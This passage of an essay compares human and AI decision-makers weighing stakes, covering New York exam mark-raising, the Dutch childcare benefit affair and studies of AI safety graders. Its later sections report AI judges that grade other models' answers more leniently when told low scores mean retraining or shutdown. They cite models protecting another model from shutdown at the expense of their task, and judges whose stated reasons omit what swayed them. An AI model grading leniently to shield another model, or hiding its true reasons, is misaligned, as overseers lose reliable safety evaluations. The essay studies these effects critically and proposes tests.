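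Judges also can't explain a difference that they don't know about or won't admit. Posner raised a similar problem with AI in his 2026 lecture, reported by the University of Chicago Law School. A model produces plausible legal arguments, but they may not be what determined its decision. The reasons that a judge or model gives are therefore poor evidence of whether sympathy affected a ruling. Outside the laboratory, there is rarely another way to check a human judge, but a court can test a model by changing the party's description, running the case again and comparing the results.

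### Likeable parties and parties with more to lose

Unlike the war crimes appeal, which varied only character, the visa case describes high stakes, because a child's life depends on the father's earnings. In the version that Ohio's judges read, however, the authorities would deport him whichever way the court ruled, and the ruling decided only whether he might first spend up to 180 days in prison. A judge who ruled for him so that he could earn the transplant money in America therefore couldn't have achieved that aim.

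The accountant with cancer had more to lose than the teenager, since a jail term would take up much of the year he had left to live. But he was also married and had no criminal record, while the teenager had beaten his ex-girlfriend, so character may explain as much of the 30-point gap as stakes do.

Katz has studied something closer to this in contracts. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up rights under a contract, or even shared a loss, when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right. These experiments do concern what somebody stands to lose, but the people in them were giving up what they themselves were owed, whereas a judge who spares a tenant is giving up rent owed to the landlord.

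## Does attention to stakes make results fairer? Evidence from exams and welfare claims

The parties in those experiments were invented, so nobody gained or lost anything from the rulings. On the Regents Examinations, New York's high school exit exams, markers raised real students' marks. Students needed at least 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects to earn a standard diploma, and for years teachers at their own schools marked the exams. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied 1.6 million of these exams, taken by about 515,000 New York City students between 2004 and 2010.

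### Too few 64s and too many 65s

Nobody recorded which marks teachers had raised, but the share they raised can be estimated from how many students got each mark. If marks depended only on the work, those numbers would change gradually from one mark to the next. Suppose that, judging by the marks further from the pass mark of 65, about 1,000 students should have got each mark from 60 to 65. If only 600 students got each mark from 60 to 64, and 3,000 got 65, then there are 2,000 too few scripts below the pass mark and 2,000 too many at it. Teachers must have raised about 40% of the 5,000 scripts that would have fallen just short.

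Dee and colleagues did this by fitting a smooth curve to the real marks, leaving out those close to the pass mark. They also examined a lower pass mark of 55, which earned some students a lesser diploma. They estimate that teachers raised about 44% of the marks that would have fallen just short, or nearly 6% of all marks.

Some of these students may have gained from the correction of genuine errors, because the state required a second marking of maths and science scripts between 60 and 64. But honest corrections would also have lowered some marks and taken others well past 65, whereas nearly all the extra scripts in those subjects were at exactly 65, the pass mark. In English, one more essay point usually added four points to the total, so a script at 61 could pass with one change and a script at 60 needed two. The marks suggest that teachers were much less willing to make two changes. New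 York's tests for younger pupils also had important cut-offs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and their marks show no bunching.

The teachers were probably trying to spare students the consequences of failing. Dee and colleagues can't prove this, but they found little support for more selfish motives. Teachers raised marks at least as often before federal and city authorities began to judge schools by exam results. In an experiment that offered schools bonuses of up to $3,000 per staff member for good results, teachers raised 41% of near misses, compared with 44% in schools without the bonus. The practice also followed the stakes for students, with bunching shifting from 55 to 65 as a 55 stopped being enough to graduate.

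### Who got the extra marks

A student's chance of help depended heavily on the school. Teachers raised 24% of near misses at a school near the bottom of the range and 56% at one near the top. The chance also depended on which teachers did the marking. A department's habits tended to persist from one three-year period to the next if its teachers stayed, and almost disappeared if they all left. Two students with equally good answers and the same diploma to lose could therefore get different results because their schools had different staff.

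Within a school, teachers were less likely to help students who had a record of bad behaviour or more than 20 absences. These students may well have been closer to dropping out, in which case they had more to lose. Teachers apparently responded to what they knew of a student's character as well as to the stakes, as the judges in the visa case may have done. Among students near the pass line, Black and Hispanic students were also somewhat less likely than white and Asian students to have their marks raised, partly because they attended different schools.

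Yet raising marks slightly narrowed the overall gap between Black and white graduation rates. More Black students scored close to the passing line, so more of them gained, even though each had a lower chance of having a mark raised. Dee and colleagues calculate that without the raised marks the gap would have been 16.1 percentage points instead of 15.6. Someone who judges fairness by the gap between groups could count this as a modest success, but the practice did not help a student who scored 62 and whose teachers raised nobody's mark.

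### How the practice ended, and what happened to the students

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the bunching. That May, state officials forbade schools to re-mark scripts that fell just short, and told teachers to mark each open-ended question only once, whatever the final total. The city then tried out marking by teachers from other schools, and by 2013 it had extended this to all its high schools. These are the shares of near misses at the 65 line that teachers raised, as Dee and colleagues estimate them:

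| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the changes | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, outside markers in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |

The first change had most of the effect. A teacher who marks an essay before anyone has added up the total can't easily tell that the student is one point short. The newspaper stories may also have frightened some teachers, but they can't explain why the practice ended in the trial schools in 2012 and continued elsewhere. The new rules took away the information and opportunity markers needed to help students, without anyone having to persuade them to care less.

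The changes also let Dee and colleagues estimate how much a raised mark had helped students. They compared students who scored around the pass line with those who scored safely above it, before and after 2011. Relative to the higher scorers, the share of students near the line who passed at the first attempt fell by about 27 percentage points, and the share who graduated fell by 4.6 points. Only some of the students near the line would have had their marks raised, so the effect on each of those students was much larger. A raised mark increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points.

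It also seems to have reduced a student's chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 percentage points. This estimate is less certain, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. But a plausible explanation is that students who failed had to learn introductory algebra properly before retaking the exam. After the changes, more of the students who had first scored near the line went on to get 75 or higher.

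Dee and colleagues estimate that, out of every 100 students who failed because their teachers could no longer raise their marks, about 50 passed a resit within two years and still graduated. Another 23 never passed but would not have graduated even with a raised mark. About 17 did not graduate but would have with a raised mark, and about 10 retook the exam and went on to advanced courses that they would otherwise have skipped. A raised mark would have greatly helped the 17 and probably harmed the 10. A teacher looking at a script marked 64 had little way of knowing which group the student belonged to, and Dee and colleagues couldn't reliably tell either, even with far more data.

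Across the city, raised marks produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year. That is a large benefit, since people without a diploma tend to earn less. But the estimates don't cover any harm to other people, such as graduates whose diplomas became less convincing to employers.

Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson found similar bunching in Sweden's national maths tests, which teachers mark themselves. Their paper, *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests* (2016), compares pupils whose marks were close enough to a grade boundary for a teacher to raise, and pupils just outside that range. According to Dee and colleagues, a raised mark led to half a year to a year of extra education, with larger gains for weaker pupils and some evidence that these pupils later earned more. Raising a mark doesn't improve a pupil's maths, so the gains presumably came from what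 the better grade allowed or encouraged pupils to do next.

Diamond and Persson also found that Swedish teachers tended to raise the marks of pupils who had done worse on the test than their earlier work would suggest. This complicates the case against the teachers, because a teacher who has seen a pupil solve harder problems all year has evidence of ability that the test doesn't show, and the raised mark may be a better estimate of that ability. But the raised mark no longer measures what the pupil did on the test, and a marker who didn't know the pupil could not make the same allowance. A school that wants a year's work to count can give it a published share of the grade.

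The results elsewhere are mixed. Dee and colleagues describe a Romanian study in which cameras in exam halls reduced cheating but also reduced poor students' access to college. In another study, American students whose middle schools had cheated on tests were more likely to drop out of high school.

### All of it or nothing

Unlike New York's teachers, Dutch officials and judges applied a rule in full to people it could ruin. The Dutch state pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance, and parents have to pay the remaining cost themselves. If they couldn't prove afterwards that they had paid their full share, the tax authority decided that they had been entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's benefit.

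A decree in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2019), gives the example of a family whose childcare provider bills €10,000 for the year. The state advances 90% of that, or €9,000, but the family pays the provider only €9,500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would have had to repay the full €9,000 because of the €500 shortfall. Under the proportional rule that replaced it, the benefit is 90% of the €9,500 the family paid, or €8,550, so the family repays €450.

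Many families received repayment demands covering several years at once, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims of the wider affair, which also included families whose payments stopped abruptly during fraud investigations. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The affair is well known partly because the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications officials should check. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used whether applicants were Dutch as a factor. This was a serious injustice, but it was separate from the all-or-nothing rule, which determined how much a family owed once officials had found a fault. If the tax authority had picked families to check by lottery, the family in the example would still have had to repay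 €9,000.

### Eight years of the same answer

Parents who kept appealing reached the judicial division of the Raad van State, or Council of State, the highest court for these disputes. It accepted the all-or-nothing rule in 2011 and kept to it until October 2019. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the court's review of its own conduct, concludes that the court should have changed course sooner and apologises to the parents.

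The rule looked reasonable in the first cases, which mostly involved parents who could prove hardly any payments. One family could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. Some childcare agencies had been committing fraud, and politicians were demanding strict enforcement. The tax authority argued that if it reclaimed only the unpaid part, parents would have no reason to pay their share, because few would get caught. The court also wanted to treat all families alike.

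But a family that can't account for any of its payments gets nothing under the proportional rule either. The harsher rule made the most difference to families who had paid nearly everything, and the court saw more and more of them from about 2015. In an often-quoted case, which the review mentions with some qualifications, a parent who couldn't account for €190 had to repay thousands. The tax authority was right that people need a reason to pay their share, but a modest fine could have given them one.

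Consistency didn't make these results fair either. Anyone who fell short by any amount lost the whole benefit, so the rule treated a family that was €190 short the same as one that was €58,400 short. Equal treatment requires deciding which differences matter, and the court had accepted a rule that ignored the size of the shortfall.

The judges did ask about the stakes. At hearings, the tax authority's representatives told them that parents could repay in 24 affordable monthly instalments, after which the authority would not collect the rest, and the judges found this reassuring. But the authority ignored some of the parents' other debts when calculating what they could afford, and other courts handled collection, so these judges rarely saw what happened next. In July 2018, in a case annotated by Barkhuysen and van Emmerik (2019), the court ruled that reclaiming the benefit from a mother of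 two did not interfere with her right to family life. A court that considers consequences needs an accurate account of them, and here the account came from the party demanding the money.

From 2015, the judges also avoided harsh results by steering about 100 cases towards settlements, in which the tax authority agreed to a better decision or a payment plan. According to the Raad van State, this helped the families concerned but probably delayed a change to the rule. The court didn't record the settlements or tell the lower courts about them, so families whose cases stopped at a lower court couldn't benefit. As in New York, unpublicised leniency helped only some of the people in the same position. It also made the rule easier to tolerate for the judges who could have changed it.

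### Judge or legislator?

On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned the rule in two judgments. Officials now had to weigh the interests at stake when deciding both what a family was entitled to and how much to reclaim. In the judgment that Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) annotate, the court explained that the many cases it had heard over the years had shown how serious the financial consequences were.

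The parents in one of the 2019 cases had received €15,937 for 2014 and could not account for €2,174 of it. The court changed only the consequences of that shortfall, without pretending that anyone had paid more than they had. This was like leaving the exam mark of 64 alone and reducing the penalty for failing. The Dutch affair therefore supports considering stakes when choosing the remedy, but not the New York teachers' method of changing the finding.

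It is harder to decide who should have fixed the rule. Parliament bore much of the blame. The Council of State's advisory division had warned that a benefit scheme on this scale needed a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from the rules when the result would be unreasonable. The government ignored the advice, and parliament voted down amendments that would have added the clause. Parliament later rejected a request from a few members to investigate how harshly the tax authority was reclaiming money. Aristotle says a judge should decide as the lawgiver would if present, but for years these lawgivers wanted strictness.

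Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who headed the judicial division, wrote in 2021 that until 2019 the division had regarded the law as mandatory, with no room for proportionality. He accepted that it could have helped sooner to correct the "system failure" of the legislator and the tax authority. The parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), was harsher, blaming the tax authority, parliament and the courts, and finding that the law had not required the strict approach.

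The inquiry has a good argument here. The statute required parents to pay their share but didn't specify what should happen if they paid only part of it. The court filled that gap itself in 2011, then filled it differently in 2019 without waiting for a new law. The district court in Rotterdam had been using a proportional rule years earlier. Its judges wrote to the higher court to explain why, and the two courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but Rotterdam never got a formal reply.

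Even so, the answer was less obvious at the time than it looks now. According to the Raad van State, legal scholars did not criticise the strict reading until October 2019. Most now think it was wrong, though more of them defend it for the provision on reclaiming money than for the provisions on entitlement. So the judges could have read at least part of the law less strictly. A hardship clause from the start would have spared families the wait, but Parliament added one only after the 2019 judgments. In February 2022, in a case about a mayor's closure of a home in Harderwijk, the court also began to test more generally whether official decisions were proportionate where the law left officials a choice.

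### One leaning in every case

Neither the exams nor the benefit claims involved an AI system making the final decision, and AI could remove some of the variation in how people decided. New York's teachers differed in how often they raised marks. An AI grader that raised every mark between 60 and 64 to a pass would remove that inequality. But it would also make 60 the real pass mark, which the exam board never chose, and far more students might stop studying once they could score 60. The estimate of 1,000 extra graduates can't simply be scaled up, because it comes from a city where students just below the pass mark couldn't count on having their marks raised.

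A study of more general leniency gives some reason for caution. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) compared high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland who gave higher or lower grades than students' test scores and other characteristics would predict. It measured generosity across all grades separately from generosity at the pass line. Teachers who were more generous at the pass line slightly raised their students' chances of graduating, as in New York. Students of teachers who were more generous across all grades did worse on later tests, were less likely to graduate and earned less. Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher one standard deviation above average in this kind of generosity reduces the combined lifetime earnings of one year's students by about $214,000.

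The two kinds of generosity often occurred together, especially in Los Angeles, where their correlation was 0.86. A developer who wants an AI grader to be lenient only with students about to fail would have to check that it isn't also inflating Bs.

The Dutch judges were closer to a machine's uniformity. More than sixty of them worked on childcare cases between 2008 and 2020, and the court tried to keep their rulings consistent. Some later said this had made it hard to raise doubts. Even so, Rotterdam's judges could disagree publicly and show that another reading of the rule was workable. If one model had decided every claim at both levels, it would probably have applied the same reading in Rotterdam. Its operator could have tested other readings on past claims and added up what each would cost families, but only if someone there already doubted the rule.

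## What AI graders do when told what depends on their verdict

An AI grader can judge the same text twice, once with the stakes in its instructions and once without. A Dutch judge who knew how much a family would have to repay could not decide the case again without that knowledge. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Context Over Content* on AI graders that check other models' answers for safety. The model that supposedly wrote the answers was the party with something to lose.

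Gupta and colleagues collected 1,520 answers to prompts from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and kept the answers fixed throughout. HarmBench consists of requests for harmful help, WildGuard of real attempts to get around models' safety training, and MT-Bench of ordinary questions that test general quality. A quarter of the answers were correct, a quarter were refusals, and a quarter were plainly harmful. The rest, which they call "incorrect", were subtly harmful or misleading. One explains which cleaning products give off toxic vapour when mixed, but leaves out the warnings that a safety guide would need.

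Three models with publicly available weights acted as judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each judge had to label every answer safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The baseline instructions were "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three each added a notice about what depended on the scores. Under the retraining notice, models with consistently low scores would be retrained. Under the shutdown notice, they would be permanently withdrawn from use. Under the deployment notice, models with consistently high scores would be released to millions of users. With 1,520 answers, four sets of instructions and three judges, the design calls for 18,240 judgments.

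Gupta and colleagues measure the effect of a notice by the verdict shift, which is the percentage of answers a judge flags as unsafe with the notice minus the percentage it flags without it. If a judge flags 40 out of 100 answers without the notice and 37 with it, the verdict shift is −3 percentage points. A negative shift means the judge was more lenient with the notice. The shift is a net figure, so a judge that changes five of the 100 verdicts to "safe" and two to "unsafe" also has a shift of −3 points.

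### More lenient, even with millions of users at risk

Gupta and colleagues report average shifts between −2.2 and −3.5 points, depending on the judge and the notice. The largest shift they highlight came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of the incorrect HarmBench answers at baseline and 23.3% under the deployment notice. If a developer held back any model with more than 30% of such answers flagged, a model with these results would be held back at baseline but not under the notice.

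Gupta and colleagues had predicted that the deployment notice would make judges stricter, since a dangerous model might reach millions of people, but it made them more lenient. They suggest that any mention of consequences may make models avoid conflict, or that training to be helpful may have made them lenient when the stakes seem high.

A simpler explanation is that the judge favours the model that wrote the answers. High scores help that model under all three notices, because it escapes retraining, stays in use or gains users, so a judge that favoured it would be lenient every time. This is plausible, since *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes protected another model from shutdown at the expense of their assigned task.

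An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling the judge that high scores are bad for the model it is grading. For example, the judge could be told that the developer plans to retire the highest-scoring models because they cost too much to run. If the judge's leniency serves to protect the other model, it should now grade more strictly, but if any mention of consequences makes it lenient, it should be lenient again.

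Leniency also isn't always a mistake. At baseline, Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged 10% of the correct HarmBench answers, which were harmless. Under each notice, it flagged only 7.3%. But under the shutdown and deployment notices, it also flagged fewer of the plainly harmful answers, 92% instead of 96%. Out of 150 answers of each kind, it raised four fewer false alarms under those two notices but missed six more harmful answers.

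As with any pass-or-fail verdict, a change from "unsafe" to "safe" doesn't show whether the judge changed its finding or its threshold. Gupta and colleagues also asked the judges for a score from 1 to 5, which could have helped distinguish the two, but they report only the verdicts.

### A recount

To show that the leniency was systematic, Gupta and colleagues divided the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, notice, benchmark and kind of answer. They report that 58 of the cells were lenient and calculate that this many would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. However, they count a cell as lenient if its shift is negative or zero. The figures in their appendix give a different count, which also includes 30 MT-Bench cells that they left out of the 72.

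| Benchmark | More lenient | No change | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| HarmBench and WildGuard together | 46 | 10 | 16 |
| MT-Bench | 13 | 3 | 14 |

Even 46 lenient cells against 16 strict ones would be very unlikely by chance if the cells were independent, but they aren't. Each judge's results under the three notices share one baseline. Qwen2.5 flagged 7.3% of the correct HarmBench answers under all three notices, so if its 10% baseline was unusually high, that one baseline produced three lenient cells. The three judges also read the same answers, and an answer that is hard for one is probably hard for the others.

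Nearly all the evidence for leniency comes from HarmBench. The shift averaged −2.7 points across HarmBench's cells and −0.5 across WildGuard's, where Qwen2.5 became slightly stricter. Gupta and colleagues say their averages of −2.2 to −3.5 cover both benchmarks, but the figures in their appendix give averages of −0.3 to −2.6. Five of the nine averages they print match HarmBench alone, so they may have left out some of the WildGuard results by mistake. The corrected averages are still all negative.

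On MT-Bench, the notices made Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 more lenient towards incorrect answers. DeepSeek-V3's shift of −12.5 points under the deployment notice is larger than the one Gupta and colleagues highlight. But every notice made all three judges stricter towards refusals. DeepSeek-V3 flagged 55% of refusals at baseline and 66.3% under the shutdown notice.

Refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful but not unsafe, so the judges were apparently using "unsafe" to mean "bad". If they were only protecting the other model, they should have gone easier on its refusals too. They may instead have taken the notices as a reason to think harder about what makes a good answer. Gupta and colleagues also list significance tests for what they call the five largest shifts. All five are lenient, but the +11.3-point shift on refusals was larger than four of them.

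### What a neutral notice would show

The baseline instructions were much shorter than the others, and every notice began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". Two notices also mentioned safety apart from the scores, one by referring to a monitoring programme and the other to an audit. The judges could have been reacting to any of this rather than to the stakes. A fair comparison needs a neutral notice of the same length and tone. It could say that the evaluation is part of a safety monitoring programme and that the developer will archive the scores. The effect of the stakes is then the difference between the judges' verdicts under the two notices.

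*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) included such a control in a study of other biases. The study tested judges that compare two assistants' answers, including eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Some prompts included a note that one of the assistants belonged to a group such as refugees or Muslims, while others included a neutral note that the assistant was a software engineer.

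They also sent each original prompt twice, since a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Beyond the changes from repetition alone, the notes about groups changed about 3 verdicts in 100 for the typical typed decision model, and the neutral note changed about 4. Without the neutral note, a researcher could have mistaken the effect of any added sentence for prejudice. These figures count changes in both directions, so they don't show that added text makes a judge lenient, but they are about as large as the shifts that Gupta and colleagues attribute to the stakes.

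The same study helps explain why ambiguous answers shifted most on HarmBench. In most of the tests, irrelevant details reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. On roughly a fifth of the prompts, some kinds of detail, such as a fake citation or an emotional tone, also moved the typical model's probability by more than 0.1 without changing its verdict. A notice about stakes could likewise change a judge's assessment without changing any verdict.

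Nobody seems to have repeated Gupta and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026 for other biases, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for the 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the newer models were no less sensitive to emotional tone. Sensitivity to the stakes could have faded as order bias did or persisted as sensitivity to tone did, so results from older models are a poor guide to how the experiment would turn out now.

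### Reasons that leave out the cause

Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments for words connected with the notices, such as "retrain", "shut down" and "consequence", and report no matches. They conclude that reading the reasoning wouldn't reveal the notices' effect.

A keyword search is a weak test of this. It would miss a remark like "this model could be in trouble". It should also produce false alarms, because the list includes "production" and "permanently", which a judge might easily use when discussing a drug recipe or an injury. It is hard to believe that thousands of texts about harmful requests contained no matches, so the search may not have worked as intended. The appendix covers only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments. For MT-Bench, it has results for only 9 to 13 of the 80 answers in each of DeepSeek-R1's cells.

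Other experiments give better evidence that judges leave out what influenced them. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels and asked again. In creative writing comparisons, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the dates were swapped, but it never mentioned the dates. For answers to factual questions, GPT-4o's gap was 30 points, and it never mentioned the dates either.

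Some judges mentioned the dates more often. Qwen3-235B did so in 57% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning an influence doesn't remove it. On creative writing its choices shifted almost as much, but it mentioned the dates only 5% of the time. A judge may therefore mention an influence in one kind of task and leave it out in another. These reasons were brief, though, and longer ones may have included things that these left out.

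Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, examined longer reasoning and replaced the keyword search with a language model that could recognise paraphrases. They had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions, and changed one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence in the application linked the applicant to a minority religion. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where that sentence changed its decision. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other.

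The models did cite many other details that influenced them, so their reasoning has some value. But a marker can explain a 65 by praising the vocabulary whether or not knowing about the scholarship made the vocabulary seem better. The way to find out is to compare marks given with and without mention of the scholarship.

### How many verdicts a test needs

A developer can run this comparison by having the grader judge each item twice, once with a neutral notice and once with a notice about the stakes. Items that get the same verdict both times don't show the direction of an effect. Suppose the stakes notice changes b% of the verdicts from strict to lenient and c% from lenient to strict. If the notice favours neither direction, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, measures how surprising the difference between b and c would be in that case.

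For example, suppose 5% of verdicts turn lenient and 2% turn strict, a shift of −3 points. With 150 items, the developer can expect seven or eight lenient changes and three strict ones. An eight-to-three split wouldn't prove that the grader is biased, since 11 flips of a fair coin come out at least that uneven 23% of the time. With 610 items, the developer can expect about 31 lenient changes and 12 strict ones, and 43 flips of a fair coin come out at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

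The number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

Here b and c are proportions, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. With b = 0.05 and c = 0.02, the top of the fraction is about 0.547 and the bottom is 0.0009, so n is about 610. A test with 150 items would detect the same effect only about 28% of the time.

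Gupta and colleagues had at most 150 answers in each cell, too few in most cases to detect a shift of this size, and they acknowledge that some cells lacked statistical power. All 1,520 answers together were enough, and one test on them for each judge and notice would have been more informative than counting cells. The results would still have needed a breakdown by kind of answer, because the stricter verdicts on refusals partly cancel out the leniency elsewhere.

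Testing an inconsistent judge takes more items. If 10% of verdicts turn lenient and 7% turn strict, the shift is still −3 points, but the random changes make it harder to detect, and the required n rises to about 1,480. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.8% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3%. Judging the same 150 items ten times would reduce this randomness, but it wouldn't show whether the effect holds for other items.

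The developer should also decide in advance which comparison matters. Someone who tests 72 cells at the 5% level can expect three or four statistically significant results even if the notices have no effect.

### Can a judge ignore what it already knows?

If a test shows that the stakes affect a grader's verdicts, the obvious remedy is to tell it to ignore the stakes. Courts similarly expect jurors and judges to disregard evidence they have heard but may not legally use. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested how well judges can do this in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), ten years before their experiment with the forged visa.

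In one case, judges set pain and suffering damages for a teacher who lost his right arm when a truck hit him. Some of them read that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, along with a reminder that the law barred them from considering this. They awarded $2.2 million on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who hadn't seen a figure. Other judges read that the lawyer had demanded $175,000, and they awarded $612,000 on average, compared with $1.4 million in their own comparison group. A few very large awards exaggerate these gaps between averages. The median award was $1 million with the high demand, compared with $700,000 without it, and $500,000 with the low demand, compared with $600,000 without it.

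Judges also had trouble ignoring evidence that they themselves had excluded. In a dispute over a film credit, some judges heard about a recording in which the man suing told his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of the 24 judges who excluded this conversation as confidential, 29% decided in his favour, compared with 56% of the 45 judges who didn't know about the recording.

There were two exceptions. Judges who excluded a robbery suspect's confession convicted him 21% of the time, compared with 18% for judges who never saw it. Judges ruling on a police search of a car also seemed unaffected by the drugs and the murder weapon the police found. But if those discoveries had made judges 10 percentage points more likely to approve the search, the experiment would have had only about a 21% chance of detecting the effect.

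Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may be more careful when an appeal court is likely to check their decision. They also suggest that the judges who knew about the confession may have required stronger evidence to offset its influence. Such a correction works only if judges can tell how much the information has affected them.

*The Psychology of Trial Judging* (Vidmar, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which Landsman and Rakos found that an instruction to disregard evidence had no effect on either judges or laypeople. Vidmar cautions that a real trial contains much more evidence and argument, which could dilute the influence of any single fact.

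Perhaps people can ignore information but don't want to. The research blog Data Colada describes an experiment with 571 people in which a judge told them to disregard an incriminating phone call the police had intercepted without a warrant. Many used it anyway, but guilty votes dropped when the judge explained the consequences of allowing warrantless searches. A confession is also good evidence of guilt, so a juror who ignores it knowingly risks freeing a criminal. A scholarship isn't evidence of an essay's quality, and a marker who understands why it mustn't count may find it easier to ignore. A developer could try giving an AI grader a reason to ignore it by explaining that other students stand to lose things the grader doesn't know about.

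### Telling models to ignore something

Instructions have had mixed results with language models. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answer when the prompt included the person's race and gender with its answer when the prompt left them out, which shows what the model would have decided without the information.

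They measured the gap in log-odds. GPT-4.1's average gap was 3.85, enough to move an even chance of "yes" to about 98% or 2%. The average grew to 4.64 when they told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known them. The instructions partly reduced the average preference for particular groups, but they also pushed individual decisions further from what the model would have decided without the information. A developer who checked only whether groups got equal results might have thought the instructions were working.

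An experiment by Christian and Mazor comes closer to deciding between two parties. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over the dishes, and included both people's accounts in every prompt. They varied only which account the user claimed as their own and the order of the accounts. Both models tended to side with the user. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other side. An AI grader that overcorrected in this way would mark down the student with the scholarship.

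Lukassen and colleagues' results may include a similar overcorrection. They told every judge to ignore the length of the answers, and all five language models from 2026 were biased against a good answer with padding added. But they didn't test the judges without this instruction, so the models might have been biased against padding anyway. The judges were also told to ignore the order of the answers, yet the order still biased all eight typed decision models. Katz and Zamir's models closely followed instructions about law and justice, but those instructions specified which standard to apply, not which facts to ignore.

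### A blind grader and a second decision-maker

Leaving the stakes out of the prompt is more reliable than telling the grader to ignore them, because the grader can't react to information it never sees. The stakes have to be removed before the grader reads anything. Christian and Mazor also gave GPT-4.1 the full story followed by a version without race and gender, and asked it to consider only the second. It no longer showed a detectable preference for particular groups, but its answers still differed greatly from those of a model that had seen only the second version.

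Many developers could make this change at once, since a safety grader doesn't need to be told whether a low score will lead to retraining. Chehbouni and colleagues propose a standard for documenting AI judges. Its 45 questions cover the purpose of an evaluation and the harm that wrong results could do, but none would prompt developers to check whether the judge has been told what depends on its verdict.

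Removing the stakes is harder when they are part of the text, as when a student mentions the scholarship in the essay itself. Someone has to decide what to cut, and clues are easy to miss. Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 edit its prompts and send them to a fresh copy of itself. After it was told to ignore race and gender, the prompts it sent never mentioned either directly, but about a third of them kept pronouns that revealed the person's gender. A grader might also guess the stakes from the task, because a list of requests for dangerous chemicals is obviously a safety test. A court deciding where a child should live can't leave out the effects on the child, because they are part of the merits.

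When someone does need to consider the stakes, the work can be divided. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence while another decides the case. This means two judges have to learn the same case. The extra work is much smaller with AI, because a developer can send the edited text to a fresh copy of the model, which adds little more than another reading.

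The second decision-maker can reintroduce bias. Christian and Mazor gave the models the answer of a blind copy that didn't know which person in the dispute was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted that answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. This produced much less bias than instructions alone, but the model still overruled the blind copy more often when doing so helped the user. Christian and Mazor interpret this as knowing sycophancy. The gap is evidence of bias, but it doesn't establish what the model knew about its own motives.

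An exam board could prevent this by limiting what the second decision-maker may change. Suppose a blind grader gives the script 64. An official or another model then learns about the scholarship and may offer a resit or pay for another blind reading, but can't alter the mark. As with other re-marking, the board should order extra readings for scripts at 65 too. It should also keep the original mark on record, so anyone can compare students who received help with those who had the same mark and didn't.

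## Can parties exploit a judge that responds to stakes?

An official who offers resits to students with a scholarship at risk has to find out who those students are, and the easiest way is to ask them. A party describing its own stakes usually has a reason to exaggerate, though the operator of an AI grader may have none when it announces the stakes.

Suppose an exam board decides that students who would face real hardship by failing should get 5 extra marks, and that this is the right number. Out of 100 students, 50 face such hardship, and all of them say so. If nobody else does, the bonus goes only to the students the board meant it for. But the other 50 can make the same claim. If 60% of them do, the board receives 80 claims, of which 50, or 62.5%, are true. The average claimant then deserves 62.5% of the 5 marks, which is about 3.1.

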